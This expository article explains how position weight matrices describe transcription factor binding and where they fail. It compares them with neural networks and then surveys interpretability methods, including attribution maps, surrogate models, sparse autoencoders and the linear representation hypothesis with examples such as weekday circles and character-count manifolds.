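The next test was DREAM5, a contest that compared 26 methods on PBM data for 66 mouse proteins. Weirauch and colleagues reported the results in 2013. Weirauch's coauthors included Zhao, from one side of the dispute, and Morris, Bulyk and Hughes, from the other.

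For most proteins, PWMs from the best methods predicted binding about as well as more complex models. They did clearly worse for fewer than 10% of proteins, or six at most. The authors said researchers should revisit earlier conclusions about secondary motifs. The contest used a different criterion from Zhao and Stormo's, but PWMs failed for only a small minority of proteins under both.

All the models in the contest learned from PBMs, so they could also learn the quirks of PBMs, and adding more methods could not fix this. A second array of the same type shares many of those quirks, so a model that has learned them will look more accurate than it is when tested on that array. The contest did use data from living cells as an outside check, but it built motifs only from PBM data.

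### Testing on a different assay

Codebook, an international project to find motifs for poorly studied human proteins, made a stricter test possible. It used five assays:

| Assay | DNA | How researchers find what the protein binds |
|---|---|---|
| PBM | designed probes | measure the signal from each probe |
| HT-SELEX | random sequences | keep and copy the bound DNA over several rounds |
| SMiLE-seq | random sequences | trap and sequence the bound DNA on a small chip |
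| Genomic HT-SELEX | fragments of the human genome | keep and copy the bound DNA over several rounds |
| ChIP-seq | the genome in living cells | extract the protein with the DNA attached to it |

Each assay has its own faults. In HT-SELEX, the pattern ACGACG often appeared to be a motif, probably because it matches a fixed stretch of DNA next to the random part. Learning this pattern would improve a model's predictions for another HT-SELEX experiment, but not for ChIP-seq. ChIP-seq can instead pick up the motif of a partner protein that binds nearby.

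Vorontsov and colleagues built PWMs from one assay and tested them on the others. They usually measured success with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen bound sequence above a randomly chosen unbound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. On both genomic assays, the best PWMs from the leading tool had a median AUROC above 0.85.

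PWMs built from artificial DNA were worse at finding sites in the genome than PWMs built from genomic DNA. The AUROC was typically 0.1 to 0.2 lower, depending on the tool, although for many proteins the difference was close to zero. Both kinds of PWM have the same format, so the independence assumption can't explain the difference. The genomic PWMs may have described the protein better, or they may have captured something about the genome around its sites. Longer PWMs did slightly better on genomic sequences but not on artificial ones, which fits the second explanation.

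A single run of a motif-finding tool often returns several candidate motifs, and in about a quarter of runs the first one listed was not the best of the top three. An analyst who took only the first could easily conclude that the protein's binding was too complicated for a PWM to describe.

### Several tables for one protein

Vorontsov and colleagues also tested whether several PWMs together could describe a protein better than one. For each of 137 proteins, they passed each PWM's highest score in a sequence to a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. They called the method Archipelago.

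When trained and tested on the same assay, Archipelago consistently did better than the best single PWM. Two to four PWMs were enough for a major improvement. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the PWMs' scores, did almost as well as the random forest. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from using more than one PWM rather than from combining them in complicated ways.

Some of these gains show that one PWM was too restrictive. ZNF43 binds both a short motif and a version with two copies of it, and a table with a fixed number of columns can't describe both well. The gain for GABPA probably has a different cause. Several GABPA proteins can bind close together, and a method that uses only the best match to one PWM misses the additional sites. Positions within each site could still contribute independently to binding.

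The results were less consistent across assays. Models trained on ChIP-seq still improved on a single PWM when tested on genomic HT-SELEX, but models trained on genomic HT-SELEX and tested on ChIP-seq often did worse than the best single PWM. Genomic HT-SELEX had supplied only a third to a half as many training sequences as ChIP-seq, and the two assays sometimes favoured different versions of a motif. The flexibility that helped the richer model describe the protein also made it easier for the model to fit the particular experiment it was trained on.

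### Neural networks against PWMs

The 2024 IBIS challenge opened the comparison to any kind of model. *Inferring binding specificities of human transcription factors with the wisdom of crowds* (Gryzunov, Penzar and colleagues, 2025) describes 372 experiments on 40 human proteins, using the five Codebook assays. Nineteen teams took part in the final, which used 30 of the proteins; the other ten were for practice. The organisers published the scoring rules in advance and kept the test data hidden.

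In one part of the contest, teams trained their models on artificial DNA and the organisers tested them on genomic DNA. The other part swapped the two kinds of DNA. Teams could submit up to four PWMs per protein, a more advanced model, or both. The organisers scored every entry against a strong baseline, a single PWM they had chosen for each protein by testing many candidates on the training data.

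The best neural networks did slightly better than the PWMs in both directions. They were convolutional networks, which scan a sequence for short patterns and combine the matches. Many other networks failed when the assay changed, and some did far worse than the best PWMs. The teams' best PWMs only matched the organisers' baseline. The two leading PWM teams used very different methods to find motifs, but both tested their candidates carefully before choosing which to submit.

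After the contest, Gryzunov and colleagues tried several other networks. Most were competitive with the best entries, and small changes to a network's design could greatly affect its performance. Three language models trained on DNA, which the team adapted to the task, did about as well as the baseline PWMs or worse.

The networks' lead doesn't show how much the independence assumption reduces accuracy. A network reads the whole DNA fragment, so it can add up several weak sites or use the bases around them, and neither requires positions within a site to interact. A PWM's performance also depends on how researchers apply it. On average, the same PWMs did better when the organisers added up the predicted binding along the whole sequence than when they used only the best match.

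The organisers also tested the models on single-base variants. People inherit two copies of most of their DNA, and at some positions the copies differ by one base. If the protein binds one copy more often than the other, a good model should predict which. This test addresses interaction more directly than the main contest does, because it changes only one base in the sequence.

Models that were better at finding binding sites were not reliably better on variants. Among models trained on genomic DNA, the best networks ranked first, followed by the organisers' PWMs. Among those trained on artificial DNA, only one network beat the organisers' PWMs, and it was not the winner of the main contest. The networks that the organisers added later found sites well but did worse than the best entries on variants.

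Gryzunov and colleagues suggest that a network may fail to detect the changed base if a stronger site is nearby, since many networks pool signals from the whole sequence. Training may also not have made the networks sensitive to such small changes. In either case, a higher score for finding sites is weak evidence that a model has learned how the bases in a site work together.

### What a good PWM can still hide

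In the main Codebook paper, *An expanded codebook of human transcription factor DNA-binding specificity* (August 2026), Jolma, Laverty and colleagues studied 332 poorly characterised proteins and 61 controls. They found motifs for 177 of the 332 and chose a single PWM to represent each one.

The team tested these PWMs on cases in which a protein bound one copy of a person's DNA more than the other and the PWM predicted a large effect. The PWMs correctly predicted the preferred copy in 1,682 of 2,260 cases, or 74%, while guessing would get about half right. Interactions between positions may not explain all the errors, because noise and neighbouring proteins can also affect the measurements.

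For dozens of proteins, the PWM with the best predictions was surprisingly flat, meaning that few or no positions required a particular base. Geneticists measure how strongly a column favors particular bases by its information content, which is 2 bits if the column allows only one base, 1 bit if it has two equally common bases, and 0 if it has no preference. When Jolma and colleagues artificially sharpened the flat PWMs, the predictions almost always got worse, even though a sharper PWM might seem a better description of a selective protein. In the earlier DREAM5 contest, the best motifs also tended to have low information content.

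A PWM may be flat because the protein tolerates many different bases. Jolma and colleagues suggest that when a protein recognises more than one pattern, a single PWM may instead be flat because it has to cover all of them. For example, the protein that binds only CG and TA accepts two of the 16 possible pairs, which gives log₂(16/2) = 3 bits of information. Its PWM has two equally common bases in each column, so it contains only 2 bits. A protein that accepted either C or T followed by either G or A would have the same PWM. Sharpening the PWM would make it miss real sites, so the flat version predicts better, even though it hides how selective the first protein is.

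The PWM format also influenced which proteins entered the collection. The team counted an experiment as successful if it produced a PWM that resembled the results of another assay and could predict them. By this rule, 155 of the 332 proteins had no motif. After checking these by hand, Jolma and colleagues judged that 83 probably don't recognise specific sequences, which leaves 72 unexplained. Some may need a partner protein or chemically modified DNA. Vorontsov and colleagues acknowledge that others may have preferences too complex for any PWM. If so, the screening would have rejected good data because no PWM could describe it. The IBIS challenge used data from the same project, so it may also have included too few of the proteins on which PWMs do worst.

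## What is lost when neural networks trained on DNA are summarised as motifs?

Neural networks like those in the IBIS challenge can learn how the bases and motifs in a sequence affect each other. But researchers usually interpret these networks by converting parts of them back into PWMs or similar tables. The tables show which short patterns the network responds to, but not how one pattern changes the effect of another. Geneticists have recovered some of that information by running experiments on the networks.

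### Turning a filter into a motif

The first layer of a convolutional network consists of filters, which are tables of weights with the same layout as a PWM. The network slides each filter along the DNA and computes the same kind of sum at every step. The network then sets negative scores to zero and often applies max-pooling, which keeps only the highest score within each stretch of DNA. Later layers combine the scores from many filters.

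To display a filter as a motif, Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, ran it over every test sequence and built a table of base frequencies from the best matches. Each step discards something:

| Step | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Keep sequences where the filter reaches 70% of its maximum possible activation | weaker matches |
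| Take the strongest match in each sequence | other matches, and where the match was |
| Cut out a window as wide as the filter and line the windows up | the surrounding DNA |
| Count the bases in each column | which bases occurred together |

The last step does little harm for a first-layer filter, because the filter's own score is additive. It can do much more harm for a deeper-layer unit or an SAE latent, because these can respond to combinations.

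Koo and Eddy give a toy example in which one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG. The next layer can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC by the order of the two matches. Suppose that a deeper unit responded equally to both sequences and to nothing else. A position weight matrix built from these two sequences would have two equally common bases in every column. It would therefore give the same score to 2⁶ = 64 sequences, only two of which activate the unit.

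### Whole motifs and fragments

A filter may also hold only part of a motif. To test this, Koo and Eddy planted known motifs for 12 proteins in random DNA and trained networks to detect which ones were present. The networks had the same filters but different amounts of pooling. Because the researchers had planted the motifs themselves, they could check whether the filters matched them. They also compared the filters with JASPAR, a public database of motifs:

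| First pooling window | AUROC | Filters matching any JASPAR motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 base (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 0.7% |
| 4 bases | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 25 bases | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |

All three networks detected the motifs well, but only the one with the widest pooling window had first-layer filters that looked like them. When pooling is fine, later layers receive the almost exact position of each match, so they can assemble a motif from pieces. Coarse pooling blurs the positions, which forces each first-layer filter to learn a whole motif. In the network without pooling, 85% of the second-layer filters matched a planted motif, but someone who looked only at the first layer would conclude that the network had learned almost none of them.

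Database matches can also be misleading. In the middle row, more than two thirds of the filters that matched a motif in JASPAR did not match any motif in the training data. A short fragment can resemble part of some motif in a large database by chance.

Networks with readable filters were slightly less accurate on real DNA, with an AUROC of 0.903 for the 25-base pooling window compared with 0.918 without pooling. Increasing the number of filters from 30 to 120 raised the 25-base network's AUROC to 0.920. The readable design therefore sacrificed little accuracy once the network had enough filters to cover the patterns.

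### Scoring the input instead

An attribution map avoids the problem of fragments by scoring the input instead of the filters. It scores each base in a sequence by its contribution to the network's prediction, using information from all the layers. One method, in silico mutagenesis, changes each base in turn and records how the prediction changes. Another, DeepLIFT, compares the sequence with a reference input and traces the difference in output back to individual bases.

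A map describes only one sequence, so researchers look for patterns that recur across many maps. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard program, TF-MoDISco, in detail. The program adds up the scores in a sliding window and keeps the segments, called seqlets, whose totals stand out from noise, which can be estimated from shuffled DNA. It then clusters similar seqlets and averages each cluster into a motif.

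The comparison works better with hypothetical scores, which estimate how much each of the other three bases would have contributed at a position. Two sites with different bases may have similar hypothetical scores, which suggests that the network responds to the same pattern in both. The program can then group the two sites.

Attribution maps have a limit that better clustering can't remove. Suppose that a network's output depends on two binding sites. In one version the output is 1 if either site is present, and in the other it is 1 only if both are. For a sequence that contains both sites, the scores are:

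| Measure | Either site is enough | Both sites are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| In silico mutagenesis, deleting one site at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

A Shapley value is an input's average contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Here, two networks that work in opposite ways have identical Shapley values. Mutagenesis distinguishes the networks, but it makes both sites look unimportant when either one is enough. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that additive attributions cannot capture cooperation between motifs, the effects of spacing, or dependence on context.

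Averaging seqlets loses more information, because differences in a motif's scores between sequences may be meaningful. Nagai and colleagues describe an alternative called SEAM, which makes many mutated versions of one sequence and clusters their complete attribution maps. This can show, for example, that a mutation in one place changes how the network uses a motif elsewhere.

### Two tables for the same protein

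In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) used these tools on BPNet, a convolutional network that predicts where the proteins Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4 bind in mouse stem cells. BPNet reads 1,000 bases and predicts the binding signal at each one. Its predictions of where the signal was high agreed with the experiment about as well as a repeat of the experiment did.

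For each cluster of seqlets, the team made a frequency matrix, which records how common each base is at each position, and a contribution matrix, which records its average attribution score. The two could look very different. Of the 51 motifs that TF-MoDISco found, 18 had frequency matrices more than 40 bases long. Most of these came from repeated DNA, often the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. The copies are nearly identical, so every column of the frequency matrix looked important, while the contribution matrices showed which shorter stretches affected the predictions.

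Nanog showed the opposite problem. Its contribution matrix had small peaks for A and T on either side of the main motif, repeating about every 10.5 bases, which is one turn of the DNA helix. The frequency matrix had no such pattern. Avsec and colleagues suggest that A and T contribute strongly to the prediction when they occur at those positions, but are not unusually common there.

Both tables have one entry per base per position, so the pattern appeared because the team filled the table with a different quantity, not because they used a richer format.

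### Inserting pairs of motifs

Neither table shows how the distance between two motifs affects binding. Avsec and colleagues measured this by treating BPNet as a simulated laboratory. A University of Washington lecture on *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* sets out the procedure. The team generated 128 random sequences, placed motif A in the middle of each, and averaged the predicted height of the binding signal there. They repeated this with motif B at a chosen distance, with both motifs, and with neither. The effect of B on binding at A is

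fold change = (h(A,B) − (h(B) − h(neither))) / h(A)

where each h is a predicted height at A's position. Subtracting h(B) − h(neither) removes the signal that B produces there by itself. If the heights are 17 with both motifs, 10 with A alone, 3 with B alone and 1 with neither, the fold change is (17 − 2)/10 = 1.5. This is the interaction formula in another form. The interaction is 17 − 10 − 3 + 1 = 5, which is half of h(A), so B increases binding at A by half.

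Repeating the calculation at many distances produced a curve for each pair of motifs. A second Nanog motif strengthened predicted Nanog binding, but the effect rose and fell with the distance between the two motifs, once per turn of the DNA helix. A Sox2 motif also strengthened predicted Nanog binding, but a Nanog motif had no effect on Sox2 binding. The combined Oct4-Sox2 motif strengthened predicted binding of the other proteins from as far as 150 bases away. A list of motifs leaves out these interactions, even if every motif on it is correct.

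Counting how often motifs occur at each distance in the genome would have been a poor way to find out which spacings matter. Of the most frequent distances, 83% came from virus remains in the genome, which carry several binding sites at fixed distances whether or not the spacing matters.

The simulations describe BPNet rather than cells, so the team also tested its predictions in living cells. When they edited two bases in the Sox2 motif, Nanog binding nearby fell sharply. When they edited the Nanog motif instead, Sox2 binding did not noticeably change. Both results agreed with BPNet's predictions, though they come from a single region of the genome. The simulations also depend on knowing which motifs to insert, so they can't find an interaction that involves a pattern the clustering missed.

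Spacing may matter less than these curves suggest. *Deep mendelian randomization* applied a causal inference method to BPNet and found that the effect of one protein on another depended much more on which proteins were paired than on the distance between their motifs. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* tested 138 composite motifs, which combine two or more binding sites, and found significant synergy in 67. Some of the 67 worked best at particular spacings, often around 7 or 11 bases. Others had broad preferences, and their synergy faded with distance until the sites acted independently beyond about 100 bases. Many pairs of motifs in a list may therefore need no extra description, but the list doesn't identify which ones do.

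### Additive and pairwise copies of one network

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one over a limited range of inputs. It can be used to measure how much an additive description of a network leaves out. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for this called SQUID. SQUID takes one DNA sequence, makes 100,000 copies with about 10% of the bases changed at random, and records the network's prediction for each. It then fits a surrogate to these predictions. The surrogate can be additive or include a term for every pair of bases.

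SQUID can also pass the surrogate's total through a curve, similar to the occupancy curve for binding energy. For one representative sequence containing a site for the protein AP-1, adding the curve raised the surrogate's R² with the network's predictions from 0.584 to 0.862, although each base still had a fixed effect on the total. Almost any two mutations in the site's seven-base core reduced the network's prediction to near background, and only the surrogate with the curve could capture this saturation.

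Seitz and colleagues compared the models on 50 sequences with two AP-1 sites each. Pairwise surrogates predicted the network even better on new mutated sequences, whether or not they included the curve. The interactions also made biological sense. Two damaging mutations in the same site did less harm than the sum of their separate effects, because one was enough to stop binding. Damaging both sites did more harm than the sum, because each site could partly compensate for losing the other.

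Leaving the saturation curve out of a pairwise surrogate model produced false interactions. In a sequence with three AP-1 sites, the model without the curve showed positive interactions of similar size between every pair of sites, because its pairwise terms were compensating for the missing curve. With the curve included, some pairs had positive interactions and others had negative ones. A richer format can therefore mislead when researchers fit it on the wrong scale.

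The size of a pairwise model also grows quickly with sequence length. By the count used earlier for binding sites, a 100-base sequence needs 301 numbers for an additive model and 44,851 for a pairwise one. Seitz and colleagues had trouble fitting pairwise models to sequences longer than about 100 bases.

Some of what an additive surrogate discards is noise. The SQUID study used three networks to predict the measured effects of single-base changes at 15 places in the human genome. For Enformer, the additive surrogate's predictions had an average correlation of 0.480 with the measured effects, compared with 0.450 for the network's own predictions. The surrogates also did better for the other two networks. Single-base changes are a favourable test for an additive model because they don't require it to predict what two changes do together.

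### Matching latents to known motifs

Researchers have also begun to train SAEs on DNA models. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applied them to the early convolutional layers of Borzoi, a network that predicts gene activity from DNA. It used the MEME motif-finding programs to link the latents to known binding sites, and identified hundreds of significant PWMs.

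Such a match is evidence that a latent responds to sequences resembling a protein's binding sites. It doesn't show that later layers use the latent, or that they use it to detect that protein's sites. In Koo and Eddy's experiment, most of the mid-range network's database matches were irrelevant to its task. Nagai and colleagues describe motif matches as indirect evidence and report that latents often contain fragments or mixtures of biological concepts.

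A match to a known PWM does not show that a latent is additive, because the procedure produces a PWM whether or not it is. A latent that responded only to CACGTG and GTGCAC would produce a PWM with two equally common bases in every column. That PWM might match nothing in a database, and a researcher could then dismiss a very selective latent as uninterpretable. Counting only the latents that match known PWMs therefore favours those that a PWM describes well. Short motifs are also most likely to appear in a network's early layers, so good matches there are little evidence of how later layers combine motifs.

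A latent that matches a known motif imperfectly is also hard to interpret. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) found latents for known binding sites in HyenaDNA, a small model. Their precision was relatively high, meaning that most places where a latent was active were annotated sites, but their recall, the share of annotated sites that a latent detected, varied. Low recall could mean that the motif is split across several latents. But if the annotations come from scanning DNA with a PWM, it could also mean that the latent depends on context and is correctly inactive at sites where the protein doesn't bind.

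Many biological concepts have no motif. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes SAEs trained on a late layer of Evo 2, a large language model for DNA. Some latents were active on genes, and others on DNA that encodes particular shapes in proteins. A table of short, aligned sequences could not describe these, so the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well each latent's activity matched existing genome annotations. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* later found that latents were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and 26 had an F1 above 0.7.

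A label that fits a latent's activity in some genomes may not fit it in others. One Evo 2 latent became known as a detector of prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into bacterial genomes. When *LAMBDA* tested the latent on more genomes, it was active in the prophage regions of some, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. The label was accurate for the examples that had made the latent well known but too broad for its overall behaviour.

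Matches can still reveal something unexpected. *Decode-gLM* found a latent for a viral regulatory element in a model whose training data was supposed to exclude viral genomes. The researchers traced this to contamination in reference databases. To find out what a latent detects, Nagai and colleagues recommend changing the input and seeing how the latent responds, an approach that worked for BPNet. Inserting a motif into random DNA, moving it, and adding a second one would test for the context and spacing effects that a PWM leaves out.

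### One motif, many neurons

An independent researcher designing a more interpretable DNA language model expected to find one neuron for CRP, a bacterial protein whose motif is 22 bases long, and another for a similar protein called FNR. Instead, the model had a group of neurons, each active at one position within these motifs. Matching the neurons to motifs would probably hide this pattern. The evidence is anecdotal and comes from a model with an unusual activation function. The researcher chose which neurons to inspect by personal judgement, and the informal account gives no counts or tests.

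If the observation is right, converting these neurons to PWMs would be misleading. A neuron that is active only at the fifth base of a CRP site has the rest of the site around it, so aligning the sequences around its strongest activations would reproduce the whole CRP motif, given a wide enough window. The neuron for the sixth base would give the same motif, shifted by one place. A database search would label all these neurons "CRP", making them look redundant and hiding that each marks a different position. A linear probe could also detect CRP sites by adding up the neurons' activations. Its success would show that the information is present, but not that the model represents the motif as a single direction.

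## What does describing a feature as a single direction leave out?

A single direction can describe how strongly a feature is present, but not that the days of the week form a loop or how a network calculates with that loop. Researchers mean several different things when they say that networks represent concepts linearly, and how serious this omission is for interpretability depends on which one they mean.

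### Several hypotheses under one name

The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some concepts as directions, and the strong form is that they represent all concepts this way. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) accepts the weak form and argues against the strong one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the hypothesis into the claim that each representation lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that an activation is the sum of a few representations. It disputes only the first claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

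Many results support the weak form. By 2013, researchers had found directions for semantic concepts in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In 2016, Alain and Bengio showed that linear classifiers could detect things like cats and dogs more easily in deeper layers of image networks. Researchers have since used linear probes to read sentiment, longitude and the state of a board game from activations. They have also changed what models write by adding a direction to the activations, a method called steering.

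Much less evidence supports the strong form, partly because of the methods researchers use. Csordás and colleagues warn that the field is converging on methods that can find only linear representations. These methods will find many directions whether or not the network also represents features in other ways, much as a project that accepts only proteins with a good PWM will find that PWMs work well.

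### Storing a feature and reading it

Even for features that are directions, storing and reading are different problems. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define linear representation as

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

where x is the activation, zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the text, and aᵢ is the direction that stores it. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature has a probe bᵢ whose dot product with x is close to zᵢ.

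A feature can have one direction for storage and another for reading. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 then has the activation 2(1, 0) + 3(1, 1) = (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" as 5 − 3 = 2, and the probe (0, 1) reads "happy" as 3. Using the storage direction (1, 0) as the probe for "cat" would give 5 instead of 2, because the two storage directions aren't perpendicular.

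When a layer has more features than neurons, linear probes can't all be exact, and each active feature disturbs the readings of others. Garg and colleagues calculated how many neurons a layer needs to keep these errors small. The number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once if any method of reading is allowed, but roughly with the square of that number if the probes must be linear. A layer could therefore store features as directions that no linear probe can read accurately.

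Adding a constant and an activation function to the probe barely changes this result, so it is also relevant to sparse autoencoders, which compute feature strengths this way. However, the bounds cover every possible combination of active features, and a network that only has to handle the combinations found in real text may need fewer neurons.

### How far the comparison with a PWM goes

The formula for x is a sum of fixed contributions, like the score of a PWM, but it is much less restrictive.

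A position weight matrix (PWM) adds up scores for single bases at single positions, whereas a network learns which parts to add up, and each part can depend on the whole text. If a model has a direction for "not good", one term in the sum represents the interaction between the two words.

A PWM's sum is also its final answer, while later layers of a network can do nonlinear calculations with x. Take the protein that binds CG and TA but not CA or TG. Suppose that one layer stores the first base as u, which is +1 for C and −1 for T, and the second as v, which is +1 for G and −1 for A. The protein binds when u and v are equal. No linear probe can read this from u and v, for the same reason that no PWM can separate the four sites. But two neurons in the next layer could compute

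max(0, u + v) + max(0, −u − v)

which is 2 for the sites that the protein binds and 0 for the others. If a probe fails at one layer, the network may simply not have computed the answer yet.

### Seven days on a circle

Some concepts need more than one direction even when nothing else is active. Suppose that a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, starting with Monday at angle 0. If α is the number of days after Monday, the position of each day is (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)):

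| Day | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along the first direction, and only the second direction separates them. Tilting the first direction by 10 degrees would give each of the seven days a different value, but the days would then be in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

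A single direction is even less useful for calculation. Tuesday and Sunday both have a reading of 0.62, but the next day's reading should be −0.22 after Tuesday and 1 after Sunday. In the plane, rotating by about 51 degrees moves every day to the next one. Rotation is a linear operation, so the circle is compatible with the broader idea that networks represent things linearly. It contradicts only the claim that each feature has one dimension.

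### Circles that models use

Two unrelated features also span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell when a two-dimensional feature is a single feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location, while different dog breeds rarely apply to the same animal. The weekday circle can't be split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, for example, if the first coordinate is 0.62, the second must be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two aren't independent.

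To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. They found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method had missed them.

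They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

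GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Finding a shape in a model's activations doesn't show that the model can calculate with it, so interventions are needed to test whether it does.

### Counting characters along a curve

A linear probe can be very accurate even when the model uses more than one dimension to represent a feature. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026, first published October 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than the visual layout, so it has to count the characters since the last line break.

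A linear probe on an early layer predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, but a single direction does not fully describe how the model represents it. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to cover 95% of their variance. A probe can still recover the count from position along one direction, just as you can work out how many steps you have climbed on a spiral staircase from your height, but that direction leaves out how the curve turns.

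The model uses the way the curve turns to detect when a line of text is almost full. Attention compares two lists of numbers by taking their dot product, which in one dimension would just multiply the character count by the line width. A count of 40 on a 50-character line would give 2,000, and a count of 45 on an 80-character line would give 3,600, although the first line is much closer to full. With more dimensions, an attention head can rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the dot product largest just before the line runs out. The extra dimensions also keep neighbouring counts distinguishable. In one dimension, 150 evenly spaced counts would have to be very close together or stretch very far from zero.

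When the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model got much worse at predicting line breaks, but its predictions of other tokens hardly changed. When they replaced the activation with the average for a different count, they could change whether the model broke the line.

Ten sparse latents covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts, with two or three active at a time. Blending neighbouring latents reproduced the 150 averages closely. The researchers describe the many pieces and connections as a "complexity tax" on the interpretation. But they found the mechanism through these pieces, after an earlier attempt with only probes and interventions had made little progress. Describing the curve directly is simpler, but it takes a lot of research time and works best when researchers already know which quantity to look for.

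A single direction is enough for the last step, checking whether the next word fits on the line, even though an earlier step needs a curve. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't, and on real text this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

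T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found latents in openly available models that also respond most strongly at particular positions in the line. The latents' automatic labels often gave no sign of a link to counting.

### Position stored as size

Csordás and colleagues found a representation that, unlike circles and counting curves, doesn't fit in a few dimensions set aside for one concept. They trained small recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. These networks read one token at a time and keep their entire memory in a single list of numbers.

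The smallest networks stored a token along the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and used the size of the vector to record the token's position. In a simplified version, the first token has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then becomes 1.01 times the direction for A plus 0.1 times the direction for B. The network outputs the largest token, A, and subtracts it at size 1, which leaves only 0.01 times the direction for A. B is now the largest, so the network outputs it next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time.

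No direction represents "A in third place". A probe for it would have to detect the 0.01 and ignore the 1, although both lie along the same line. But the network needs only 30 directions, whereas a separate direction for every token in every position would require nearly 300, and the second-smallest networks had only 64 dimensions.

To test this account, the researchers tried to replace one stored token with another and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. Each method assumed a different format, and the table gives its success rate:

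| Dimensions in the network | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each pair of neighbours | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion method also worked on the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that a network uses the format the edit was based on. The evidence that the smallest networks use onions is that both linear methods failed and the onion method worked.

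These networks are a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but it is unclear how far the result applies to language models. An onion representation suits a list that the network reads back in order, but it can't give access to an arbitrary item. Large models also have to fit many features into limited space, so Csordás and colleagues suspect that they could develop something similar, but did not test this.

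### A sum of shapes

A natural way to extend the hypothesis is to replace directions with shapes. Bhalla and colleagues, who studied how SAEs break up manifolds, write an activation as

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

where each m is a point on one manifold, each f places that manifold in activation space, and only a few manifolds contribute at a time. An activation for a hot Tuesday might be a point on the weekday loop plus a point on a temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds and use it as a working model, without claiming that networks satisfy it exactly.

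Allowing curves doesn't by itself allow interactions between concepts. The model is still additive, so Tuesday contributes the same list of numbers whatever the temperature.

An SAE can divide up the weekday loop in several ways:

| Outcome | Latents for the loop | Active on a Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace capture | a small group spanning the loop's plane | the same group as on other days |
| Shattering | one for each stretch of the loop | only the latent for that stretch |
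| Dilution | many, with overlapping ranges | several, partly redundant |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, in which latents cover different regions of a manifold. Capture is the easiest to interpret, because one small group of latents describes the whole manifold and their activation strengths change smoothly along it.

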